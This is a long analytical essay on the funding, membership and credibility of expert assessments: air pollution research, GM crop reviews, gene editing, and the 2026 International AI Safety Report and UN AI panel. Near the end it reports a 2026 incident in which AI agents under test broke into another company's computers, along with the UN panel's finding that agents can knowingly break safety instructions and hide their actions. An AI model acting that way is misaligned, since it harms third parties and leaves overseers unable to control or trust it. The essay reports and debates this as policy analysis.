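A regulator can also accept a finding about deaths but leave it out of its cost-benefit calculations. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the EPA has decided to stop putting a money value on better health when it sets air pollution limits. Dockery had credited such calculations with saving the standard. In 2011 the White House budget office estimated that one fine-particle rule had benefits of at least $19 billion a year and costs of $7.3 billion.

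The Health Effects Institute still has sponsors from both the regulator and industry. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the EPA alongside Ford, General Motors, Toyota and other vehicle makers, with ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute among its other supporters. The public funding looks less secure. The EPA has moved to eliminate its Office of Research and Development, which *HEI Sponsors* lists among the offices that support the institute. The White House's *The President's 2027 Budget* would cut the agency's funding by 52 per cent, to $4.2 billion. Congress rejected a similar plan the year before, according to the Environmental Protection Network (2026), which opposes the cuts.

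Without public money, the institute would depend on companies and be open to the suspicion it was designed to avoid. Keeping the money may not fully restore the balance, because joint funding reassures outsiders when the two sponsors want different answers. In the 2026 case, the regulator and the main business lobby were asking the court for the same thing.

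## Genetically modified crops: two assessments that lost opposite audiences

The Health Effects Institute's rival sponsors funded its work jointly but had no hand in the text. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD) instead brought rivals together. Between 2002 and 2008, it put companies, campaigners, farmers' groups and governments on one governing body and asked about 400 experts to work out what farming research should do until 2050. The largest seed companies withdrew before it was finished. In 2016, the US National Academies assessed genetically modified crops with a committee of 20 scientists. Industry was content with the result, but campaign groups rejected it.

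Both assessments covered crops that engineers create by altering a plant's genes directly, often by inserting one from another species, rather than by crossing plants. Companies have sold these crops since the 1990s, and most either survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide.

### How a question about one technology became a question about farming

The World Bank wanted a policy on genetically modified crops. It talked to biotechnology, pesticide and seed companies in 2000 and to campaign groups in 2001, according to the World Bank's *International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science, and Technology for Development* (2010), a review by the Bank's evaluation unit that has the same title as the assessment it reviews. According to *Independent Evaluation of IAASTD* (Elliott, Trigo and colleagues, 2009), the companies wanted a clear statement from the Bank on the controversial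 technologies, while the campaign groups distrusted anything the Bank sponsored. The campaign groups joined because they hoped a wider study would be harder for biotechnology companies to dominate and less likely to end in an uncritical endorsement.

The organisers agreed to a wider study, first extending the subject to all agricultural science and technology. At a meeting in Cork in June 2003 they added "knowledge", to include what farming communities had learned over generations without scientists. When governments approved the plan in Nairobi in 2004, the question was how this knowledge, science and technology could reduce hunger and poverty, improve rural livelihoods and health, and make development fair and sustainable. Biotechnology became one of eight themes in the final synthesis, alongside others such as trade, climate change and women in agriculture.

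The new question also changed what counted as evidence. Much traditional knowledge has never appeared in a scientific journal, so the organisers' rules admitted sources that were not peer-reviewed. The rules also accepted that people with different views of the world could read the same evidence differently. This approach was reasonable for a study of how poor farmers manage their soil, but it made arguments about whether a particular seed raises yields much harder to settle.

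### Who chose the authors

Governments held 30 of the governing bureau's 60 seats, not counting its two chairs, and international organisations held 8. Private companies formally had the same representation as campaign and development groups, with 6 seats each. Farm producers also had 6, and consumer groups had 4.

The authors mattered more, and the balance among them was less even. Governments, organisations and individuals could nominate candidates. Staff in Washington sorted the nominations, and a candidate was accepted unless four bureau members objected. Some members said they had no time to study the lists. Campaign groups saw the opening and deliberately sought out and nominated suitable people. One interviewee told the World Bank's evaluators that the process was "a battle for control of the pen".

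Travel funding also skewed the selection of authors. The project paid no travel costs for those from rich countries, who made up about 70 per cent of the total, and the World Bank's evaluators thought this favoured people with light workloads, outside funding or a cause to promote. Few farmers were involved, and of the six producers' representatives on the bureau, only one could have been expected to speak even partly for intensive crop farming.

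Participants' opinions of the choice of authors varied with where they worked. In Elliott and colleagues' survey, which drew 230 usable replies, 46 per cent of respondents from international research centres and technical agencies rated the choice below average, compared with 8 per cent of those from campaign and civil society groups.

### What the authors wrote about biotechnology

The draft that provoked the companies was cool towards biotechnology but not hostile to it. *Deserting the hungry?* (2008), an editorial in *Nature*, said the draft's summary gave more space to the risks of biotechnology than to its benefits. The draft described the evidence for high yields as inconclusive. It also warned that if governments gave biotechnology more prominence, the industry could gain more control over agricultural research in developing countries, leaving scientists fewer chances to train in other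 fields.

Some passages of the full assessment were more favorable to genetic modification. The main global report said that giving up the technique would slow crop research and leave humanity more vulnerable to climate shocks. But the World Bank's evaluators found that the tone became more negative between the long reports and the short synthesis. The key findings in the summary for decision makers barely mentioned the subject.

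The evaluators also checked the 23 works cited in one important section on genetically modified plants. About half were neutral, and only one or two were favourable. The section presented 19 of the 23 in a way that would worry a minister considering allowing the crops. The evaluators then compared a chapter of the assessment with the technology chapter of the Bank's own *World Development Report* on agriculture. The two chapters cited 205 and 124 works, with only 6 in common.

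The evaluators chose which section to count, and their employer had just published a competing report, so an IAASTD author could fairly ask for someone else to check the figure of 19. The figure of 6 is harder to dispute because anyone can compare the two reference lists. Two groups of experts writing about the same subject at the same time had read almost entirely different literatures, so neither could have checked the other's conclusions without starting again.

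### When and why the companies left

Accounts of the departure give different dates, partly because it happened in stages. *How the science media failed the IAASTD*, a 2008 article on GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, puts the resignations of Monsanto and Syngenta in October 2007. *The mobilization of international expertise for global governance in IAASTD* (Labbouz and Treyer, 2010) also places them in late 2007. Some reports date the walkout to January 2008 because the news became public only in the middle of that month, when CropLife International, the companies' trade body, explained the decision to Nature.

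The companies left in different ways. Elliott and colleagues report that two Syngenta authors resigned and CropLife then withdrew its sponsorship. According to Labbouz and Treyer, Syngenta's representative left the bureau, while Monsanto stopped funding the project. CropLife had contributed $125,000, and the World Bank's evaluators found that it eventually agreed to pay what it still owed.

CropLife said that its members could not get their views into the drafts, especially the view that biotechnology is key to reducing poverty and hunger. It cited rising demand for biotech seeds among farmers in developing countries. Deborah Keith of Syngenta, who had been one of five original authors on the biotechnology synthesis, wrote that the draft made claims the evidence did not support. She also complained that nobody had examined organic farming as strictly as biotechnology.

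Industry representatives also criticised the procedure. In July 2007 the bureau had told chapter authors to make their text more balanced, but the representatives said this instruction was conveyed without much conviction. They also said that authors ignored reviewers' comments and left out favourable studies. The World Bank's evaluators thought some of the industry's complaints were justified, especially those about how the organisers had chosen participants.

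Angelika Hilbeck, an ecologist at the Swiss university ETH Zurich who had worked on the same five-person team as Keith, gave the authors' answer in *The IAASTD report and some of its fallout*. By her account, Keith never raised her objections with her co-authors, who learned of them from a magazine article, and did not deliver the drafts she had promised. Hilbeck wrote that if facts were missing, the companies had had three years to supply them.

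She argued mainly from the crops' record. Using the industry's own figures, she calculated that six countries grew 98 per cent of the world's genetically modified crops. Farmers there planted mainly four crops with two engineered traits, and weedkiller-resistant soybeans alone made up almost two thirds of the total. She had also watched a project to develop insect-resistant maize for East Africa, which was still unfinished after ten years. She concluded that the industry was upset because the authors had reported results instead of repeating promises.

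Hilbeck's figures are a good answer to the claim that biotechnology was already feeding the poor, but a weaker guide to the next 40 years, which the assessment was also supposed to cover. The World Bank's evaluators pointed out that a new farming technology typically gives way to another within five or six years, and that food production would have to nearly double by 2050. They also noted that genetically modified crops had spread to about 4 per cent of the world's cultivated land in ten years, while farming without ploughing had taken some 50 years to reach 7 per cent. Nature's editors took a position between the two sides, calling the draft over-cautious and unbalanced but adding that most agricultural scientists would agree that biotechnology cannot end hunger by itself.

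### Leaving as a tactic

Some supporters of the assessment suspected that the companies wanted to discredit a report they could not change. *How the Science Media Failed the IAASTD* (republished by Global Agriculture), the article that dates the resignations to October, argues that parties usually abandon long negotiations when they expect to gain more by undermining the agreement than by signing it, and that they have to leave publicly for this to work.

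The evidence for a planned attack is mixed. The companies made no public statement for about three months, and Elliott and colleagues describe the departure as discreet at first. CropLife told Nature that it might come back if the other participants became more even-handed. A party that only wanted to wreck the report would probably have been louder and left closer to the final meeting in April 2008. But offering to return if the text changes is a way of bargaining.

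Elliott and colleagues cite a simpler account from William Clark, who helped develop the idea that audiences judge an assessment by its relevance, credibility and legitimacy. He observed that a stakeholder can refuse to take part, take part while keeping a way out, or commit to the result. Nearly everyone in this assessment had kept a way out. At the start, a World Bank vice president had assured the campaign groups that they would have the right to leave if the process turned out not to be open.

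The companies could have stayed and put their objections in the report, because the project's rules required an annex describing any significant difference of opinion that remained. The union and business members of Johnson's automation commission had put their objections in that commission's report. By leaving, the companies gained press coverage and avoided appearing to endorse the text, but their case is missing from the report. Their opponents also lost something, since a report critical of biotechnology would have carried more weight if a seed company had signed it. Adam (2008) reported in The Guardian that Greenpeace, a member of the assessment, urged the companies to reconsider.

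The organisers had no good way to stop the quarrel. The director, Robert Watson, had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where peer review and side meetings usually settled disputes. He left authors to work out their differences, and Elliott and colleagues concluded that this failed where the two sides started from different ideas about what farming is for. No one seems to have asked the bureau to persuade CropLife to stay.

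### Which governments signed

Representatives of 61 governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008 to approve the summaries. Hilbeck counted 54 governments that accepted the global summary at the meeting and at least four more that did so soon afterwards, which is consistent with the World Bank's figure of 58. Elliott and colleagues give 57.

Australia, Canada and the United States did not approve the report in full. All three praised the work, and the organisers printed their reservations in an annex. The American delegation objected to the treatment of biotechnology and to several passages on trade. Canada wanted more balanced and objective analysis behind some of the assertions. Australia said it could not agree with every assertion and option. China had joined the United States in complaining that the synthesis was unbalanced on biotechnology, but it was not among the three.

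The three governments represented large farm exporters, and two of those countries, the United States and Canada, were among the main growers of genetically modified crops. Several governments that signed stressed that this would not affect their positions in trade talks. Approval by 58 governments was therefore a weaker endorsement than it sounds, since signing committed them to little.

### What the evaluators concluded

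The World Bank and the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries, helped fund the assessment. Elliott and colleagues did the first evaluation for the Bank and included the ratings that the Facility requires. They rated the outcome satisfactory. The assessment had delivered its reports, and most participants said they had learned from people they would not normally meet. But the evaluators thought the organisers should have expected conflict and prepared for it with rules of conduct, trained facilitators and an agreed way to settle disputes.

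A year later the World Bank's evaluation unit, whose review also served the fund, lowered the rating to moderately unsatisfactory. The project had cost about $12 million, or roughly $25 million including unpaid time and travel. That was about five times the cost of the Bank's *World Development Report*, which was better known, according to a survey in Africa. The unit found little new in the reports, no convergence of views on genetically modified crops, and no sign that any country had changed its research plans because of them.

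The unit discounted some of the evidence for the higher rating because most of the people who had rated the reports had also written them. Even these participants were divided in a familiar way. In the 2009 survey, 67 per cent of respondents from civil society groups gave the reports one of the top two ratings for usefulness in talking to policymakers, while none from the international research centres and technical agencies did.

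Labbouz and Treyer agree that the assessment failed to produce a consensus, but suggest judging it as an attempt to change what people argue about. By that measure it did better, because organisers of later international meetings on food and research invited its leaders to present an alternative to intensive farming. Campaigners also used it to change the debate. In a joint statement, civil society groups called the report a "sobering account of the failure of industrial farming", and Greenpeace announced that leading scientists saw no role for genetic engineering in solving the food crisis. But Watson, citing the same findings, told a committee of the US Congress that genetically modified crops could offer a range of benefits in the longer term.

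### The academies' committee of 2016

In May 2016 the US National Academies published a report on past experience with genetically engineered crops and their prospects. Private foundations, including the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, and the US Department of Agriculture paid for it. Fred Gould, an entomologist at North Carolina State University, chaired the 20-member committee. Most members were university scientists in fields such as plant breeding, weed science, toxicology and economics. As usual on the academies' committees, nobody represented a company or a campaign group.

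The committee also tried to reach critics by hearing about 80 speakers at public meetings and online sessions, including prominent opponents of the crops, and by reading more than 700 public comments. An appendix summarised the comments and directed readers to the parts of the report that dealt with them, so critics could check whether the committee had taken up a point. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had no such way to check.

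Its members drew on more than 900 publications. On health, they reviewed animal feeding studies and the composition of the foods. They also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten the foods since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little of them. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes and several other conditions did not diverge in a way that pointed to the crops. The committee found no substantiated evidence that the foods then on sale were riskier than food from conventionally bred plants. Comparing whole countries cannot rule out a small effect, because diets and medical care differ in many other ways. The members also acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

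The findings on yield were less welcome to the industry. Insect-resistant crops had protected harvests where pests were bad. But yields of American maize, cotton and soybeans had been rising for decades, and the committee saw no sign in the national figures that genetic engineering had sped up the increase. It found no conclusive evidence that the crops had harmed the environment, but it did find that relying on one weedkiller had bred resistant weeds, which had become a major problem for farmers.

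Trade groups and most newspapers led with the finding on safety. Campaign groups had already made up their minds, and Food & Water Watch, an American group that opposes the crops, published an attack on the academies' ties to industry around the time the report appeared.

### Six members and the meaning of a conflict

In 2017 Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University professor who studied money in science, and Tim Schwab, who had worked for Food & Water Watch, published a study in PLOS ONE of the 20 committee members' patents and company research funding. They found that six members had at least one financial conflict of interest that the report did not disclose. They also pointed out that the academies themselves received corporate money.

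The academies replied that all the members had complied with their policy, and that it was unfair for outsiders to apply a different definition. The dispute was largely over what counts as a conflict. The academies defined a conflict much as the ozone treaty's code does, counting only current interests that could impair someone's objectivity or bring an unfair advantage. Krimsky and Schwab counted relevant patents and funding whether or not the academies judged them to have this effect. A plant scientist with a patent on a gene could therefore have a conflict under Krimsky and Schwab's definition but not under the academies', without hiding anything.

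Even if the academies applied their rules correctly, the rules let them decide in private which interests mattered and tell readers there were no conflicts. Readers who distrusted the academies had no list of members' interests to check. The ozone panel at least put its members' declarations online.

The count does not show that the six changed the findings. For that to happen, their colleagues would have had to miss or accept the bias, and a seed company would not have wanted the yield finding. But Krimsky and Schwab could damage the report's standing with people who had expected a different answer without proving bias. The figure of six in 20 was also much easier to repeat than the findings of a review of 900 publications.

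Federal law already barred the academies from appointing members with conflicts of interest unless the conflicts were unavoidable and publicly disclosed. The academies now also print these disclosures in some of their reports, naming the member and explaining why no one else was suitable. They disclose only what they themselves judge to be a conflict, so under the definition used in 2016, this practice would not have changed that year's report. Rules for members also don't cover the institution itself. In 2023 The New York Times reported that the academies had accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, whose company made the painkiller OxyContin, while advising the government on opioids.

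### Question, members or evidence?

The two assessments agreed most closely on yields, and neither found that the crops had clearly delivered what their makers promised. Seed companies gave that finding as one reason for leaving one assessment but tolerated it in the other, so it cannot explain the walkout by itself. The companies also objected to other parts of the assessment they left, including its warnings about corporate control of research and its preference for small-scale, ecological farming.

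These followed largely from the question. Suppose a district has 100 farms of 20 hectares and 900 farms of one hectare, all growing maize that yields 2 tonnes a hectare and sells for $200 a tonne. A company introduces an insect-resistant seed that raises the yield to 2.2 tonnes a hectare and costs an extra $10 a hectare. Every large farm buys it, but only 180 small farms have the cash at planting time. The district's harvest grows from 5,800 to 6,236 tonnes, and the price drops to $190.

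Each large farm now earns $160 a year more. A small family that eats one tonne of its maize and sells the rest gains $18 if it bought the seed and loses $10 if it did not. The 720 of 900 small farms that did not buy it are therefore slightly worse off, although households that buy maize pay less. A committee that is asked whether the seed is safe and raises yields will confirm the company's claims, but one that is asked whether the seed helps poor farmers will report that it hurts most of them unless somebody lends them money. Both reports would be correct, and the company will want to quote only the first.

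The choice of members made the difference larger. An entomologist and a rural sociologist notice different things in that district, and each tends to know the literature of their own field. The IAASTD question required sociologists, and campaign groups worked hard to nominate people who shared their concerns. The academies' question required plant scientists, many of whom work in a field that companies help to fund. Both choices of expertise were reasonable, but each also moved the membership towards one side.

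Different standards of evidence mattered most where the evidence was thin. The academies' committee looked for substantiated signs of harm and reported that it had found none. The IAASTD report described many of the risks as still unknown. Both statements can be true of the same studies. A company reads the first as confirmation that the crops are safe and the second as an accusation, while a campaigner reads the first as complacent.

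Of the three causes, the question each assessment addressed probably mattered most, because it shaped the other two. The cases cannot prove this, since nobody repeated either assessment with a different question. They also took place eight years apart, and the 2016 committee had much longer experience to draw on.

Probably no choice of members could have kept both audiences for the IAASTD question. More seed company authors might have kept CropLife in the room, but the campaign groups had joined to prevent an industry-led report and had been promised a way out. A smaller group working on Africa managed better, according to GMWatch's *Nature on IAASTD and bangmfood*, a reprint of a *Nature* piece. Multinationals and environmentalists in that group agreed that African countries could not do without new farming technologies and that every one of them needed safeguards. They managed this by agreeing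 on very little, and a minister could not use the agreement to decide which seeds to allow.

The World Bank's evaluators suggested a compromise in which small, carefully chosen teams would first study the disputed topics, with funding to take evidence from all sides. The wider group would then test their findings, and the final report would set out each remaining dispute, along with the missing evidence and the political positions behind it. This might have kept the companies involved until the end, because they could have argued about yields before anyone discussed the future of farming.

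The academies might have kept the trust of some critics by appointing a critic to the committee, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for the review of its Reactor Safety Study. Removing the six members whom Krimsky and Schwab named would have answered one complaint, but the other 14 would have read the same studies and probably reached the same view of the health evidence.

### The argument over gene editing

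Gene editing has revived the dispute in a different form. It lets a breeder change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without adding any from another species. In 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting edited plants from most EU rules on genetically modified crops if the changes were few and small enough to have arisen through conventional breeding.

Two public agencies then assessed the proposed test. The French food safety agency, ANSES, concluded in December 2023 that the number and size of the changes were a poor basis for judging equivalence, because a small change can greatly affect how a plant works. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) replied in July 2024 that the test was scientifically justified, since similar changes already occur through natural mutation and ordinary breeding. Neither agency included companies or campaigners among its assessors. They disagreed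 largely because ANSES considered what a change does to the plant, while EFSA considered whether breeders could have produced it anyway.

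## International reports on AI: the Safety Report and the UN panel

The seed companies withdrew from the world farming assessment, but 58 governments still approved its summaries. Government approval is also the best-known feature of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988, and people often compare international reports on AI with its work. Two such reports came out in 2026. A team of experts published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February, and a new UN scientific panel published its first report in July. Governments asked for both reports but could not approve or change the text of either.

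### What governments do at the climate panel

All of the IPCC's member countries meet in a plenary that sets rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and helps define the questions for each report. Scientists assess the published research and write the chapters, and governments review the drafts. Government delegates then agree on the wording of the summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) described this as a balance between political legitimacy, which governments grant to bodies that respond to their priorities, and scientific credibility, which depends on freedom from political influence. Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

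The UN panel wrote in its report that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, meaning AI models that can do many different tasks. If governments had to approve that sentence, the American and Chinese delegates might ask for "a small number of countries" instead. A delegate from a country that depends on foreign models would want the names kept, because her government worries about depending on those two countries. Everyone might eventually accept "companies in a few countries", which is true but less useful. However, no government that approved this wording could later dismiss it as somebody else's opinion.

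That shared ownership is the main gain, but it takes time. At ten minutes a sentence, a 400-sentence summary would take about 67 hours to approve. The IPCC's full cycle lasts six or seven years, partly because experts and governments review drafts thoroughly, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Readers may also wonder what the delegates took out. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues, all researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, call the government-approved summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem".

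The delay would matter far more for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held for a six-year cycle, these tasks would become more than a thousand times longer between the first outline and the last report.

### A report with a chair and no approval

In November 2023, governments at an AI safety summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report*. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He has ultimate responsibility for the text, and he and more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research institutes, had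 "full discretion" over it.

Governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which advises on the report by commenting on a draft. The panel does not endorse any policy. The report names 29 countries that sent nominees, including China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The writers decide which comments to use, as the project teams at the Office of Technology Assessment did.

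Britain has more influence over the Safety Report than other governments do, at least over the logistics. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The Crown owns the copyright. The Safety Report disclaims any connection between its findings and the views of the governments that supported it, but a government that distrusted Britain could still cite the report's British address as a reason to doubt its independence.

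The Safety Report's reviewers are easier to identify than those in most of the older cases. Besides 24 senior advisers, the report lists 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about 30 organisations under the heading of civil society, none of which is a trade union. One of the 30 is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies. Five others, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ people who helped write the report. The reviewers may have been rigorous, but they provided less outside scrutiny than the length of the list suggests.

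Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and leave the decisions to governments. They describe what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### How the Safety Report handles doubt

The International AI Safety Report separates documented harms from risks that are uncertain but could be severe, and it often notes where evidence is missing. For example, it reports that criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but that there is little systematic data on how often this happens or how much damage it does. On biological weapons, it reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice. This is a weaker claim than saying that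 the models would help.

According to the summary, AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. It also draws on scenarios and forecasts by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Presenting three paths is more honest than giving a single confident forecast, but each government can pick the path that suits it, as it could with the early estimates for methyl bromide.

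The Safety Report's writing group included people who disagree about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who doubts that superintelligence will soon remake society, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development. This resembles the choice of reviewers for the Reactor Safety Study, whose known biases ran in both directions. But that study's critic could add footnotes under his own name. The Safety Report has a general disclaimer that it may not represent the views of the chair or any other contributor, and it lists names without showing who disputed what.

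### Who stood behind it

Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote forewords to the report. Narayan called it an essential tool for policymakers. Vaishnaw also supported it but added that fair access to computing power and data was essential for India and other developing countries. At India's AI summit that February, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo discussed the findings with Bengio and the director of the British institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

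The United States is not among the countries named as nominators, but many of the writers and advisers are at American universities and think tanks, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. The report therefore lost little expertise, and no American official could delay it over its wording. But the absence also left the government with the most influence over the leading companies free to treat the findings as a matter for other countries.

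The companies' position is less clear. All 18 companies reviewed a draft, but that does not mean they accepted it, and the published list does not show what changes they requested. None of them is Chinese, although two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers.

Some campaigners now have less reason to use the Safety Report. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. After consultations, Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects, partly to leave them to the new UN panel, so that they could concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

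### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the two bodies mostly powerless but potentially able to set the agenda.

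Governments had argued for months over how close they should be to the scientists. Developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a modest channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance. According to Oweke, richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Campaigners also feared government control. In June 2025 the digital rights group Global Partners Digital (2025) urged governments to give outsiders a broader role in selecting members, arguing that a purely state-led process would undermine balance.

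The UN then held an open call for five weeks, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 of them based on expertise, discipline, region and gender, taking governments' nominations into account (United Nations' *FAQ* describes the criteria). No country could have more than two members. The final list had 19 women and 21 men, including two members each from the United States and China. The free-speech group ARTICLE 19 had warned that inclusion could be merely symbolic without an explicit commitment to human rights and gender equity, as Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* reported.

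The resolution had passed without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one on the appointment of the panel's members, calling the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Britain voted in favour and said the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence and its ability to reflect different views.

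Members of the UN panel serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Their elected co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, had been senior advisers to the Safety Report.

Governments on all sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. These members may know things that academics do not, as the engineers on the ozone committees did. But the organisers of the ozone assessment at first excluded employees of companies that made the chemicals under review. The panel's July report lists each member's country but not their employer,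 so readers have to look up which four work for technology firms.

### Six weeks to write it

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came out on 1 July, less than a week before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members had first met in March. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and Ressa told reporters at a UN briefing that they had written the text in about a month and a half. The UN had announced an annual report for July, but the panel called this one "preliminary".

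The UN panel's members found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on a test of 2,500 very hard questions had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The members also gave the unequal spread of AI much more space than the Safety Report did. The United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and models served only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. Other sections covered benefits in health, farming and education, and the rights of children.

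The panel's haste shows in small errors, such as listing at least four works twice among its 386 references. Haste also limited outside review. The panel describes its report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, whereas the Safety Report went through that consultation before publication.

The General Assembly had asked for an account of scientific consensus and disagreement. The members instead printed a disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Ressa, however, described it as the minimum on which all 40 agreed and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, readers would benefit from knowing which findings some members wanted to state more strongly and which findings others resisted.

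The panel's members do report disagreement where studies conflict. On jobs, for example, they cite an American study that found a relative decline of about 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They suggest that national institutions explain the difference, although there could be other reasons. Readers learn what the evidence is, but not how the panel's own economists and computer scientists would weigh it.

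### Facts, preferences and the missing recommendations

Reporters at the July briefing repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. One pointed out that the American government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then let them return, and asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence.

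A French reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science without getting governments to act. Bengio replied that the UN had deliberately separated the work of scientists, who would establish what is true, from that of governments, who would discuss what people want in the Global Dialogue. He said that mixing the two distorts the truth, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as a partial example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep the two apart.

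The separation is a good answer to the charge of uselessness only if the panel keeps to it, and it has not done so entirely. Its members wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to address AI's neglect of languages and cultures, which is effectively a recommendation. They also suggested national safety institutes and a global fund. The Office of Technology Assessment had the same difficulty. A panel makes some value judgments when it chooses which problems are worth solving, even if it leaves the solutions open.

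Critics disagree about which values influenced the report and the panel. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, asked whether the UN wanted the best research on AI safety or a body that would promote its wider goals for social development. It also pointed out that panel members are unpaid, so experts from poorer countries may struggle to take part. Tucker and colleagues criticized the Safety Report for nearly the opposite bias. They thought it put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first, covered the harms of existing systems less thoroughly, and did not explain these priorities.

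### The first brief

The panel can publish thematic briefs on urgent subjects between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief covered an incident that summer in which OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, and the agents broke into another company's computers.

In its announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked in an incident involving AI agents. It considered it a graver lesson that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of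 control. But it concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control the next ones.

Oweke had warned three months earlier that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and this one appeared as an "advance unedited version". Ressa had said in July that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, but the panel used its fastest procedure for the question that divides AI experts most sharply. Ashton Carter's paper on missile defence had also skipped the usual safeguards.

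Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) soon argued, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, that the brief blamed the model for a company's failure. In their view, the agents did what their makers had built them to do. Somebody gave them a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced no rules, so they took a harmful shortcut. They also objected to passages about agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group, arguing that a model's written reasoning shows only which words are plausible given its training. They wanted the panel to start from the company's legal liability.

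The panel had anticipated part of this criticism. The brief says that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. It adds that this behaviour results from companies' choices about training, testing and access. It also discusses liability, but says it is hard to apply to advanced AI because courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care. The critics replied that the rest of the text lacked this caution.

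The two accounts conflict less than the argument suggests, because a company can be careless about security and also train agents that ignore instructions. Liability gives the company a reason to fix both problems, but its engineers may still not know how to fix the second. The disagreement matters because each account puts a different remedy first, and the panel's choice of incident and framing gave one of them an advantage.

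### A definition without developers

The July report had drawn the same complaint about responsibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it dropped the word "human-defined". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 followed the newer text but still described AI systems as designed to operate with some degree of autonomy. The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning anyone who designs them or sets their goals.

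Salvaggio thinks that this wording makes AI look like a force of nature and that the omission will spread into policies built on the report. He connects it with Bengio's warnings about machines that act in ways their designers did not expect, which he considers useful advertising for the companies that sell them.

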